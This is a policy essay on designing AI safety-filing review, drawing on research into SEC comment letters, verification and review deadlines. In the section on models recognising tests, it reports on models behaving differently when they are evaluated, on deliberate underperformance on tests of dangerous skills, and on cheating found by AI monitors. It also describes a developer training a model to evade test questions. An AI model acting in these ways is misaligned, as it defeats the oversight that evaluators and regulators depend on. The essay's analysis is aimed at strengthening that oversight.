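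The study's main weakness is that it can't isolate the effect of the missing accounts, because the act changed many things at once. It also introduced confidential filing and relaxed the limits on what companies could tell investors before an IPO. The result still makes sense, because if a form no longer requires a number that the staff need, they will have to request it by letter from each company.

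### Changes to the share price

Companies usually sell IPO shares for less than the shares' closing price on the first day of trading. Economists call this underpricing, and many see it partly as compensation for investors who know less than they would like. If the SEC's review gave investors better information, we might expect less underpricing.

Li and Liu (2017), in *The oversight role of regulators*, found that companies cut their offer price if they received comment letters, and cut it further the more they corresponded with the SEC. The effect was larger for companies with stronger incentives to hype their shares. Underpricing was about the same however many letters a company had received, but companies with more letters did better in the long run. The sample contained 659 companies that went public between May 2005 and December 2011, according to Alpha Architect's summary of the same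 name. Of these companies, 473 had received an average of seven letters each, and 186 had received none.

Li and Liu argue that the letters restrain hype. In their account, a company starts with an inflated price, the staff make it tone down its prospectus, and demand falls until the company accepts a realistic price. That would explain the price cuts, but not why the shares then outperformed, since a correctly priced share should on average do no better than any other. Alpha Architect suggests that the letters may have made the prospectuses too negative. If so, the staff helped buyers at the expense of the companies, which sold their shares too cheaply.

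The comparison group of 186 companies without a letter is also surprisingly large, since SEC staff generally review every IPO. Some may have filed excellent drafts, but others may have received letters that are missing from the data, in which case the comparison group includes companies that did get letters.

Lowry and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in returns when they looked at the subject of the comments. Revenue recognition was the staff's main concern. When the staff were more concerned about it, the shares performed worse after the IPO and were harder to trade, existing shareholders sold more of their own shares, and the company was more likely to withdraw the offering. Investors had not found these problems on their own.

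Both results could be right. Counting letters gives a question about revenue that looks invented the same weight as a request for plainer English, so the count is a poor measure of what the staff found. An AI regulator should therefore be wary of judging its reviewers by the number of comments they write.

*Stock exchange oversight and investor quotes*, a study of Chinese IPOs, examined the prices that institutional investors offer. It measured the intensity of a review by the number of questions the stock exchange asked, or by how much the length of the prospectus changed. After more intense reviews, fewer investors submitted quotes, and the quotes differed less from one another. Investors paid more attention to questions that indicated regulatory oversight than to requests for facts. The quotes may have been closer because investors understood the company better, or because investors with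 unusual opinions had stayed away.

### Weak filings attract more letters

SEC staff don't issue comments at random, and all of these studies have to account for that. Tran (2021), in *Essays on the determinants and effectiveness of SEC reviews of IPO registration statements*, examined companies that went public in the United States between 2005 and 2017. The staff reviewed a company more extensively if it was large, old or likely to go bankrupt, or if it lacked a high-quality auditor. A company at risk of bankruptcy will probably disappoint its investors whether or not the SEC comments on its filing.

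A made-up example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose 200 companies go public, 100 with weak filings and 100 with strong ones. After a short letter, investors later sue 40% of the weak filers and 10% of the strong ones. A long letter lowers these rates to 30% and 5% because it makes the company fix its mistakes. The staff send long letters to 80 of the weak filers and 20 of the strong ones.

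| | Weak filings | Strong filings | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long letter | 24 of 80 face a lawsuit (30%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Short letter | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The long letters helped both groups and prevented nine lawsuits. But a researcher who saw only the last column would find that companies with long letters faced more lawsuits, and might conclude that the letters did harm.

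Researchers try to compare weak filings with other weak filings by matching companies on size, industry and similar traits, but these are only rough substitutes for the quality of the draft. An examiner can see that a paragraph about a company's largest customer is evasive, for example, but that information isn't in any database researchers could use for matching.

Comparing a company with its own past can cause the opposite mistake, making a useless letter look helpful. Suppose a company files a confusing report in the year of a complicated merger and gets a long letter about it. The next year's report will probably be clearer even if the company ignores the letter, because the merger is over.

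Studies of completed IPOs also omit the companies that withdrew. If a question about revenue exposes a serious problem and the company withdraws, the letter may have saved investors a lot of money, but there is no offer price or later returns to study. This omission could explain part of Li and Liu's result, since the companies that got through a long correspondence may have been better than those that withdrew.

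### Companies already on the stock market

Reviews of companies that are already public are a somewhat fairer test. According to Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC must review each of them at least once every three years, so some reviews happen because they are due rather than because the SEC suspects a problem. But the comment letters still go to companies whose reports raised questions.

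Two studies from 2017 found improvements after SEC comment letters. Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson, in *SEC Comment Letters and Firm Disclosure*, found that companies changed their later disclosures and that the information gap between companies and investors narrowed. Johnston and Petacchi, in *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting*, reached a similar conclusion from the bid–ask spread, the difference between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share. Dealers widen the spread when they fear trading with somebody who knows more than they do, and the part of the spread that reflects this fear shrank after reviews. These studies are more convincing than a raw comparison of companies, but both are still open to the merger problem, since a company tends to get a letter when its reporting is at its worst.

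Letters can also influence companies that don't receive any. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, found that a company that had received no letter changed its description of its risks more if the SEC had commented on the risk descriptions of an industry leader, a close rival or many of its peers. This spillover also complicates research, because if companies without letters improve too, comparing them with companies that received letters will make the letters look less effective than they were.

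One good comment from an AI regulator to one developer might greatly influence the others, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and most are close rivals. Suppose the staff asked OpenAI whether a user could assemble a cyberattack from permitted requests. If the other developers could read the question, they would probably check their own safeguards before their next filing.

### Better reports, same habits

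A company can satisfy a reviewer without giving up the behavior that caused the concern. One well-studied example is earnings management, which means making reported profits look better. In accruals-based earnings management, a company changes an accounting estimate, for instance by assuming its equipment will last 12 years instead of eight. In real earnings management, it changes its operations, for instance by cutting research spending just before year-end or offering big discounts so that customers buy in December instead of January.

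SEC staff seem to notice some earnings management. Tran found that they reviewed IPO companies more extensively if the companies appeared to be managing accruals. The evidence was weaker that they did so when companies had cut discretionary spending, and Tran found no sign that they detected companies that had manipulated their sales. These are estimates, because researchers infer earnings management from how far a company's figures differ from what they would expect, so a fast-growing company can look like a manipulator without being one. The findings also show only where the staff looked harder, not whether the companies stopped managing their earnings.

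*The Switch-Up* (Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) found that listed companies changed how they managed earnings after receiving comment letters. They relied less on accruals, such as optimistic estimates of how long equipment will last, and more on real business decisions, such as cancelling a research project to reach a profit target. This could be worse for shareholders than no letter, because an estimate can be corrected later, but a company that cancels a research project may lose a product.

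*Public Enforcement of Securities Laws in Weak Institutional Environments* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in China, using letters that the Shanghai Stock Exchange sent about annual reports. Companies that received letters were more likely to amend those reports, and their share prices fell when the letters were announced. But the study found no significant effect on the companies' financial reporting practices. This result is particularly relevant to AI because Chinese investors at the time rarely enforced disclosure rules through private lawsuits, and lawsuits over a confidential model filing are also unlikely. Letters to AI developers might therefore also improve the filing under review but change little else.

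An AI developer could make a similar switch. Suppose the staff keep asking how many attempts a model got at each hacking task. The developer starts to report this properly, but also trains the model to refuse questions that resemble the test. The reported score is now accurate and complete, but the model may be just as useful to an attacker who words the request differently. This is closer to canceling the research project than to changing the estimate, because the developer has changed the model itself. To catch this, reviewers should change their questions often and ask what the developer did to the model after seeing its first results.

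### The case for ending IPO review

Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, thinks the SEC should consider getting rid of IPO comment letters. He argued this in *Make IPOs Great Again*, a January 2025 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, and expanded the argument in *IPO Modernization* (2026), a submission to the SEC. The agency was collecting ideas for simplifying IPOs, and the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also made submissions, according to the SEC's *IPO Modernization* page.

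The SEC's staff began writing comment letters because they had to make a new disclosure system work. Congress hadn't planned for the letters when it wrote the 20-day rule into the Securities Act in 1933, but it ratified the practice in 1940. Platt thinks the practice was sensible at the time. Almost nobody could teach companies the new rules. Investors filed only 32 lawsuits under section 11 between 1933 and 1951, so companies had little reason to fear the consequences of a misleading prospectus. Many buyers were ordinary people, and companies that needed a lot of money had few alternatives to the public market.

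Platt argues that this has changed. Companies can now hire specialist lawyers and auditors and copy from thousands of earlier filings. In one recent period, investors brought class actions against 10–20% of companies after their IPOs. The buyers are mainly large institutions with their own analysts. SEC staff have less at stake than the underwriters and know less about the company, so they are unlikely to find something important that everyone else has missed. Platt cites studies in which SEC comments reduced neither underpricing nor class actions. An early one, Ertimur and Nondorf's *IPO Firms and the SEC Comment Letter Process* (2006), found no clear sign that the letters improved investors' information.

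The letters cost money and cause delays. Platt estimates that the average first letter raises 40 to 60 issues and that the delay is four to five months. *The role of corporate political activity* (2022), a study of politically active companies, also notes earlier findings that more letters distract managers and raise the cost of compliance. From records obtained under FOIA, Platt estimates that around 40% of companies that start the process never complete a transaction. Some companies file for an IPO mainly to get a better price from a company that wants to buy them. Former SEC lawyers appear to get better results for their clients, and companies receive fewer and milder comments if their auditor used to employ the SEC reviewer.

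Besides abolition, Platt offers three milder reforms. Companies could opt out of review, the staff could choose between full, limited and no review for each filing, or the SEC could turn its recurring comments into public guidance.

### Does the case hold up?

Some of Platt's numbers look high for current IPOs. Recent first letters have averaged far fewer comments, and even SpaceX, whose first letter was unusually long, began trading 74 days after submitting its first draft. The 40% of companies that never finish also include some that found a buyer or ran into a falling market, so it isn't clear how many quit because of the SEC.

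Better Markets' *IPO Modernization* (2026), a submission from an investor advocacy group, replies that regulation isn't why fewer companies go public. It cites research by Ewens, Xiao and Xu, which found that removing every regulatory cost added since 2000 would not reverse the decline in IPOs. Companies stay private because private investors will give them all the money they need. This is a good answer to the general claim that regulation caused the decline. But comment letters are much older than 2000, so the research doesn't measure their cost, and Better Markets doesn't claim that they work.

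Lowry and colleagues offer the better reply. If investors don't independently discover the revenue problems that SEC staff raise, then underwriters, lawyers and analysts aren't catching everything. Research on mergers supports this. In *The Role of External Regulators*, Liu, Shu and colleagues studied 2,527 deals involving publicly traded companies, announced between 2005 and 2017. Deals that received SEC letters took longer, but they were more likely to go through and more likely to have their price revised. Liu and colleagues also found that the amendments companies made in response contained new information relevant to the price. Mergers have plenty of well-paid advisers, so by Platt's reasoning the staff should have had little to add there as well. However, the staff choose which deals to comment on, and none of the study's several corrections for this is as good as random assignment.

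The studies that support Platt have the same problem. If the staff write most to the companies most likely to be sued, the letters could prevent many lawsuits and still appear to prevent none, as in the example of the 200 companies. His own argument also has some tension in it. If he is right that acquirers treat SEC review as a kind of certificate, they apparently believe they can learn something about the company from it. They could be wrong, but they are supposed to be sophisticated enough not to need the SEC's help.

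None of the studies compares the value of better disclosure with the cost of waiting for it, so Platt may still be right that the letters aren't worth the delay for an ordinary IPO. He accepts that reviews of listed companies' regular reports add significant value, since fewer people are pressing those companies for information. So his objection is to reviewing documents that many capable people have already checked.

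### What an AI regulator could expect

Frontier AI today looks more like the stock market of the 1930s than the one Platt wants to deregulate. Few people have written a safety case, and there is no collection of successful ones to copy. AI has no equivalent of investors' lawyers, and many of the people at risk can't protect themselves. The fourth condition fits less well, because a developer that disliked the review could keep its model for internal use or launch it only abroad. But someone who agreed with Platt about IPOs could consistently support comment letters for AI models, at least until outside auditors and experienced safety lawyers made them unnecessary.

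His idea of turning recurring comments into guidance would suit AI especially well. If the staff have asked three developers the same question, they should add it to the form and use their next letter to ask about something else.

The SEC evidence gives good reason to expect clearer and fuller filings, particularly on the points the staff ask about, but no direct reason to expect safer models. The studies measure documents, prices, lawsuits, accounting and completed deals, not whether a company's products became less dangerous. There is little reason to think the products did, because SEC staff can make a carmaker describe its faulty brakes but can't make it repair them.

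AI letters could do more than that, since the staff could ask for a new test, and the test could reveal a danger that the developer then fixes. To find out how often this happens, the regulator should record what each comment led to:

- the developer changed the wording
- it added a result it already had
- it ran a new test
- it changed a safeguard or the release plan
- it changed nothing.

If nearly all comments led only to new wording, the regulator would be spending a lot of money on editing. Even a long list of new safeguards wouldn't prove that the letters had caused them, because the developer might have been planning them already. The regulator could learn more by randomly choosing, for each filing, whether the section on cyberattacks or the one on biological weapons gets a second reviewer, and then comparing how much the two sections change. With only a few dozen filings a year, the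 answer would take a while. But the SEC has been sending comment letters for about ninety years without running such an experiment, and researchers still disagree about whether the letters work.

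## Checking that the filing is true

SEC staff can ask a company why its revenue rose, but they don't examine its books. An outside accounting firm does that before the company submits its draft. The firm's auditors write to the company's banks to confirm balances, count some of the goods in its warehouses, and trace a sample of sales back to contracts and payments. Then they sign an opinion on the accounts. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors. In 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, it found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the typical audit is probably better.

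An AI regulator couldn't rely on a profession like this. Accountants have detailed rules on when a sale counts as revenue, but AI developers have no equally settled rules on, say, how many attempts a model should get at a hacking test. Somebody would have to check both that the reported results are correct and that they give a fair picture.

### Misleading without a false sentence

A developer that files everything on time and doesn't dodge any threshold can still mislead the regulator with true statements. Most documented cases come from marketing, where developers want high scores. In a safety filing they would want low scores on dangerous abilities, and the same methods can lower scores too.

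A company can make its model look better by choosing favorable tests or comparisons. In February 2025 xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 model beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a mathematics competition. Grok 3 was scored on its most common answer out of 64 attempts, and the chart left out the OpenAI model's score under the same rule. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's model was ahead when each model got one attempt. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts.

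A developer can also make too little effort to draw out a model's abilities. When the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it warned that it had worked quickly with simple tools and that more effort would probably produce higher scores. A developer that quoted the scores without the warning would make its model look weaker than it was. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) still had only 10 business days of access and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. Neither case shows a developer holding back on purpose, which would be hard to prove because a deliberately weak test looks much like a rushed one.

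Reporting only the best run can make a result look better than it is, even if nobody changes a number. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the study, but the statistical problem is simple. If 27 equally good models each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. To make a model look safer in a filing, a developer would report the lowest score on a test of dangerous abilities.

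The tested version may also differ from the released one. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Meta mentioned in its announcement that this version was experimental. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Outside evaluators face the same problem when they test a model early. METR (2026) tested a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". A filing that cites such a test should list what the developer changed afterwards.

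Finally, a developer can leave out models it uses internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. Including recent internal models made that argument much harder to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9.

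### When the model recognizes the test

Testing a model is unlike auditing a prospectus because the model can behave differently if it recognizes the test. A developer might therefore report every result honestly and still be wrong about how the model will behave in use.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from ordinary use in 1,000 transcripts. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Today's models are much more capable, so they are probably better at recognizing tests.

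Some evidence suggests that a model can behave differently when it recognizes a test. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output referred to a possible test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated safety assessment. That figure excludes any cases where the model recognized a possible test but its output didn't mention it. When researchers weakened the model's internal signs of recognizing a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

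A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using another AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this. Partly from this review, METR concluded that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, though the review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

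Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized official emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. An unreleased AI model can't be observed in public use, so the regulator should ask for samples and records of incidents from ordinary use inside the company, and compare them with the test results. An honest developer needs this comparison as much as the regulator does, because a model might behave badly as a result of its training without anyone at the company intending it.

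### METR's access to Anthropic

The dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a reader can miss without internal data. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

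In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

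METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may well have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. This is a milder criticism than saying Anthropic had hidden a dangerous model, though an early warning that comes months late isn't much use.

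The same day, METR published a longer study of research at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the study from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed training metrics, figures on computing use, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They did not request or receive access to try those models themselves.

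Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their evidence included a combined benchmark score that had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very uncertain.

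Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other developers. METR could report that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

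Anthropic doesn't dispute the main findings. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. In early November the company told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it amended its registration statement to say it had. It based the change on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't worked on the study or seen the redacted material, thought the threshold had already been crossed.

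On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by December 11, arguing that a reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

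Byrne is right that these are different questions. A committee may be worse at keeping secrets than a specialized regulator, so Anthropic could have good reason to hesitate in this case. But the law would require Anthropic to give the regulator the private version in a pre-deployment filing. The regulator's staff could compare it with the public version and ask Anthropic to tell the public that the estimate was close to two, without publishing any of the evidence behind it.

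### Which remedies catch which problems

The regulator could rerun tests, send in an independent verifier, or rely on employees to report what the filing leaves out. Each would catch different problems:

| Problem | Government rerun | Verifier with internal access | Whistleblower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable choice of tests | Only if staff add tests of their own | Yes, if the developer keeps records of every test | Likely |
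| Too little effort | Yes, if government testers try harder | Often, from records of time and attempts | Likely |
| Best run only | Often, because a rerun gives a more typical score | Yes, from the test logs | Likely |
| Different version | Yes, if testers get the version for release | Yes, from the model's history | Likely |
| Internal use left out | No | Yes, from usage records | Likely |
| Model recognizes the test | Rarely | Sometimes, from records of ordinary use | Only if staff have noticed |

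### Rerunning a sample

Suppose a filing reports 40 results, 4 of them are wrong, and the regulator reruns 10 at random. It misses the errors only if all four are among the 30 results it leaves alone. The chance of that is

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30.

The regulator therefore has about a 70% chance of rerunning at least one wrong result. With only 5 reruns, the chance falls to about 43%. To reach 95%, the regulator would have to rerun 21 of the 40.

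The calculation assumes that the developer can't predict which results the regulator will choose, and that rerunning a wrong result always exposes it. The second assumption is optimistic, because a model's scores vary from one run to the next and a small difference may be chance. If a rerun exposed a wrong result only half the time, 10 reruns would catch at least one wrong result about 42% of the time, slightly less often than 5 reruns that never missed one.

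How the regulator picks its sample also matters. Rerunning a whole group of related tests is probably cheaper than setting up ten unrelated ones. But if the 40 results fall into eight groups of five and all four errors are in one group, a regulator that reruns two groups has only a 25% chance of finding them. It would have the same chance of finding a single error by rerunning 10 individual results chosen at random. A single result can be the one that matters most, so the staff should always rerun the results on which the safety case depends and choose the rest at random.

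The calculation covers only misreported results. If the developer chose 40 easy tests and reported the results correctly, the regulator could rerun every test without finding an error. It should therefore spend part of its testing time on tests the developer didn't choose.

### Who pays the verifier

An independent verifier can look for what the developer left out, but a verifier that depends on the developer for its income has a reason not to look hard. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally factories chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution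 standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. An AI regulator could easily copy all of these changes, and Americans for Responsible Innovation already proposes passing verifiers' fees through a fund.

A verifier that takes no payment from developers can still depend on them. METR is funded by donations and accepts no pay for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A verifier that annoyed a developer might lose that access.

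The developer may also control what the verifier can publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the METR review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November study, METR could at least tell readers about important redactions.

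A statute should settle these terms in advance, giving the verifier a legal right to the records it needs and letting the regulator decide disputed redactions. Someone outside the company should also compare the public and private versions of each document, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The verifier's drafts need similar protection. When Anthropic planned to correct its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could still see what METR had thought of the uncorrected report. A similar rule would make the FRONTIER Act's exchange between verifier and developer more useful.

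### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees know about tests that were left out of the filing. They may also know that a colleague stopped testing when the scores began to look bad, which the logs might not show. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. But if only four people worked on a test, the company can probably guess who reported a problem with it.

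The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same share of California's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $100,000–300,000, which might not make up for losing a job and unvested shares at a leading AI company. A regulator that wanted whistleblower tips would need a separate fund for rewards.

Whistleblowers can also be wrong, or know only part of what happened. An engineer may know that the company dropped a test without knowing that another team replaced it with a harder one. A tip should therefore lead to a request for records or a rerun of the tests before any penalty.

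The penalty for a deliberate lie should rise as the chance of getting caught falls. If launching a month early is worth $100 million to a developer and the regulator would detect the lie 25% of the time, the fine has to exceed $400 million to make lying unprofitable on average. Much smaller penalties could deter the people who sign the filing if they were personally liable. Neither kind of penalty would help with problems that nobody at the company knows about. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its filters for dangerous content that, according to the cybersecurity blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it.

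The law also has to define what counts as misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under part of the SEC's main antifraud rule when a company merely stays silent, only when its silence makes a statement misleading. Section 11 of the Securities Act also covers required facts left out of registration statements. An AI statute should follow section 11 and require developers to list every relevant test they ran, every version they tested and every run they discarded. A developer that left out its worst result would then have broken a specific rule, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove that the remaining results were misleading.

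## Setting the deadline and ending the review

A developer with a launch date needs to know how long the regulator may take and what happens if the staff still have questions at the deadline. The SEC's experience is relevant to both, and this section starts with what happens to its reviews when too many filings arrive at once.

### What suffers when reviewers are busy

Schmidtke (2020), in *Essays in Finance*, studied 922 IPOs between 2004 and 2018. Schmidtke estimated how many urgent filings each SEC office had under review on each working day, and compared this with the office's workload at the same time of year in the two previous years. Schmidtke classed the busiest fifth of office-days by this measure as high workload. IPOs come in waves and create much of the offices' work, so 40% of them began on a high-workload day.

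The first comment letter took about 27 days and contained about the same number of comments whether or not the office was busy. But busy offices sent about 14% more stock comments, which were nearly identical to comments other companies had just received. Their later letters had about 11% fewer comments than the same company got at quieter times. After the first letter, busy staff also answered faster and were about a quarter more likely to finish on any given day.

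Together with the stock comments, the faster answers suggest less careful reading more than greater efficiency under pressure. Share prices also support this interpretation. The usual link between SEC concerns and cuts in the offer price almost disappeared in busy periods, and stock comments had no clear link to price cuts at any time. First-day returns were also about 2% higher after busy reviews, perhaps because investors had to do more research themselves and wanted a discount for it. This result is less convincing, because busy periods tend to be hot markets, when new shares jump anyway.

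Reviews of annual reports face a different problem, since no company is waiting for permission to sell anything. More than 70% of companies end their financial year in December, so their reports arrive at about the same time. Gunny and Hermis (2019), in *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities*, found that the SEC sends fewer letters during these busy periods and takes longer over them, but concentrates on the worst cases. They found no evidence that it misses more of the serious problems.

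Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, studied reviews of annual reports when IPOs and mergers unexpectedly take up the staff's time. According to Schmidtke, they found that the letters contained fewer comments, involved supervisors less and led to fewer changes. An AI regulator would face the same temptation to neglect models already in use whenever several launches were pending, so it should reserve some reviewers for incidents and updates.

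Reviewers may also come under political pressure. Gounopoulos, Loukopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Corporate Political Activities and the SEC's Oversight Role in the IPO Process*, looked for signs of it in 937 IPOs from May 2005 to December 2018. They counted a company as politically active if it had paid lobbyists or donated through a political action committee in the latest election cycle. The 107 active companies received more comment letters than the others, but the difference was small. The estimates imply that a company that spent $350,000 would get about half a letter more than one that spent nothing, compared with an average of four letters.

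Companies with politically active auditors, underwriters or venture investors got slightly fewer letters. Gounopoulos and colleagues think this is because those auditors, underwriters and investors handle many IPOs and have more to lose from a bad filing. These IPOs showed somewhat fewer signs of poor accounting, which supports that explanation, but SEC staff may also go easier on well-connected banks. Earlier studies they cite found that politically active companies face fewer enforcement actions and smaller penalties. If comments are harder to influence than punishments, AI developers will probably do most of their lobbying at the end of a review, when an official decides whether the model can launch.

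### How long the staff should have

In Schmidtke's sample, an average of 156 days passed between a company's first filing and its first day of trading. The SEC's staff had the documents for only 58 of those days. The average response took 18 working days for the first letter, 10 for the second and 8 for the third.

An AI statute could set similar limits: 20 working days for the first letter and 10 for each later one. Three rounds would then take up to eight weeks of the staff's time. The clock should stop while the developer prepares its answers, because otherwise the developer could use up the time by answering vaguely. The staff could abuse this pause by sending a trivial question on the last day, so after the first letter they should ask only about new material or answers that didn't resolve an earlier comment.

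Whether the staff can meet these limits depends on how many reviewers there are. Suppose that developers submit 30 filings a year, each filing takes 100 person-days to review, and each reviewer works 220 days a year. These are assumptions, but 100 person-days is not extravagant, since the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case spent nearly 80 on that document alone. The regulator would need

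30 × 100 ÷ 220 ≈ 14 reviewers.

That is enough only if the filings arrive evenly. If ten arrive together and the staff have 20 working days to review them, the regulator needs

10 × 100 ÷ 20 = 50 reviewers.

Competing developers sometimes launch models around the same time. In November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic released GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 within two weeks.

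| Reviewers | Time to review ten filings | Share of the year's working time that 30 filings use |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 71 working days | 97% |
| 25 | 40 working days | 55% |
| 50 | 20 working days | 27% |

In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI. If a reviewer costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 40 reviewers and leave nothing for computers. The EU's evaluation unit is about the same size, with 36 staff. Either could handle the yearly average but not the rush, and both have other work. By May 2026 CAISI had averaged about two evaluations a month, and a full review would take much more work than an evaluation.

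Hiring 50 people would leave many of them free for most of the year, though they could spend that time rerunning tests and checking models already in use. It would be cheaper to employ about 25 and spread out the work. If developers give notice when training starts and file a draft when their staff first use the model, the regulator will see a rush coming months ahead. When several filings arrive together, it could also extend the deadline once by ten working days, as long as it announces the extension publicly.

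Reviewers should also be able to move between developers. The SEC already seems to do this. In 35 of the 922 IPOs, the review apparently went to an office that didn't normally handle the industry, and this happened more often when the usual office was busy. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the government to have enough expertise to examine developers but too few people to examine all of them continuously, so its blueprint allows for private verifiers.

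### The 20-day rule and the 2025 shutdown

To guard against a slow regulator, the Securities Act makes a registration statement take effect automatically 20 days after filing. Each amendment normally restarts the count. Companies usually opt out with a clause on the cover so they can choose the day they set the price.

Companies had reason to change this habit when the federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025. With most of its staff on leave, the SEC couldn't review new offerings or declare them effective. A company could leave out the clause and wait 20 days, but it would ordinarily have had to state its price at the start and risk the market moving during the wait. On October 9 the SEC's staff said they wouldn't object if companies using this route left the price out until the end.

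Several companies went public during the shutdown. MapLight Therapeutics, a drug developer, began trading in late October. Navan, which sells travel-booking software, followed on October 30 and raised about $923 million. Navan's shares fell 20% that day, but the drop is weak evidence about the value of SEC review, because the company had filed publicly in September and the staff had probably finished most of their work before the shutdown.

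The rule worked acceptably because investors could read each prospectus during the 20 days, and the directors and underwriters were still liable for errors in it. If the same rule applied to a confidential AI filing, a model could launch without anyone outside the company having read the evidence. An AI statute should therefore classify its reviewers as essential staff who keep working during a shutdown. If it doesn't, it could pause the deadline, but only for a limited time, because a shutdown can last for weeks and has nothing to do with the safety of a model.

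### Three ways to end a review

**Automatic launch.** The developer may launch when the deadline passes. This protects it from a slow or hostile regulator and gives officials little power to abuse. But the review would be weakest when the staff were busiest, and a developer would have little reason to answer a difficult comment well.

Under a written clearance rule, the developer must wait to launch until the regulator approves in writing. SEC review normally works this way in practice. Clearance gives developers the strongest reason to answer the regulator's comments properly. But it also lets an official stop a launch by doing nothing, without giving a reason that anyone can challenge.

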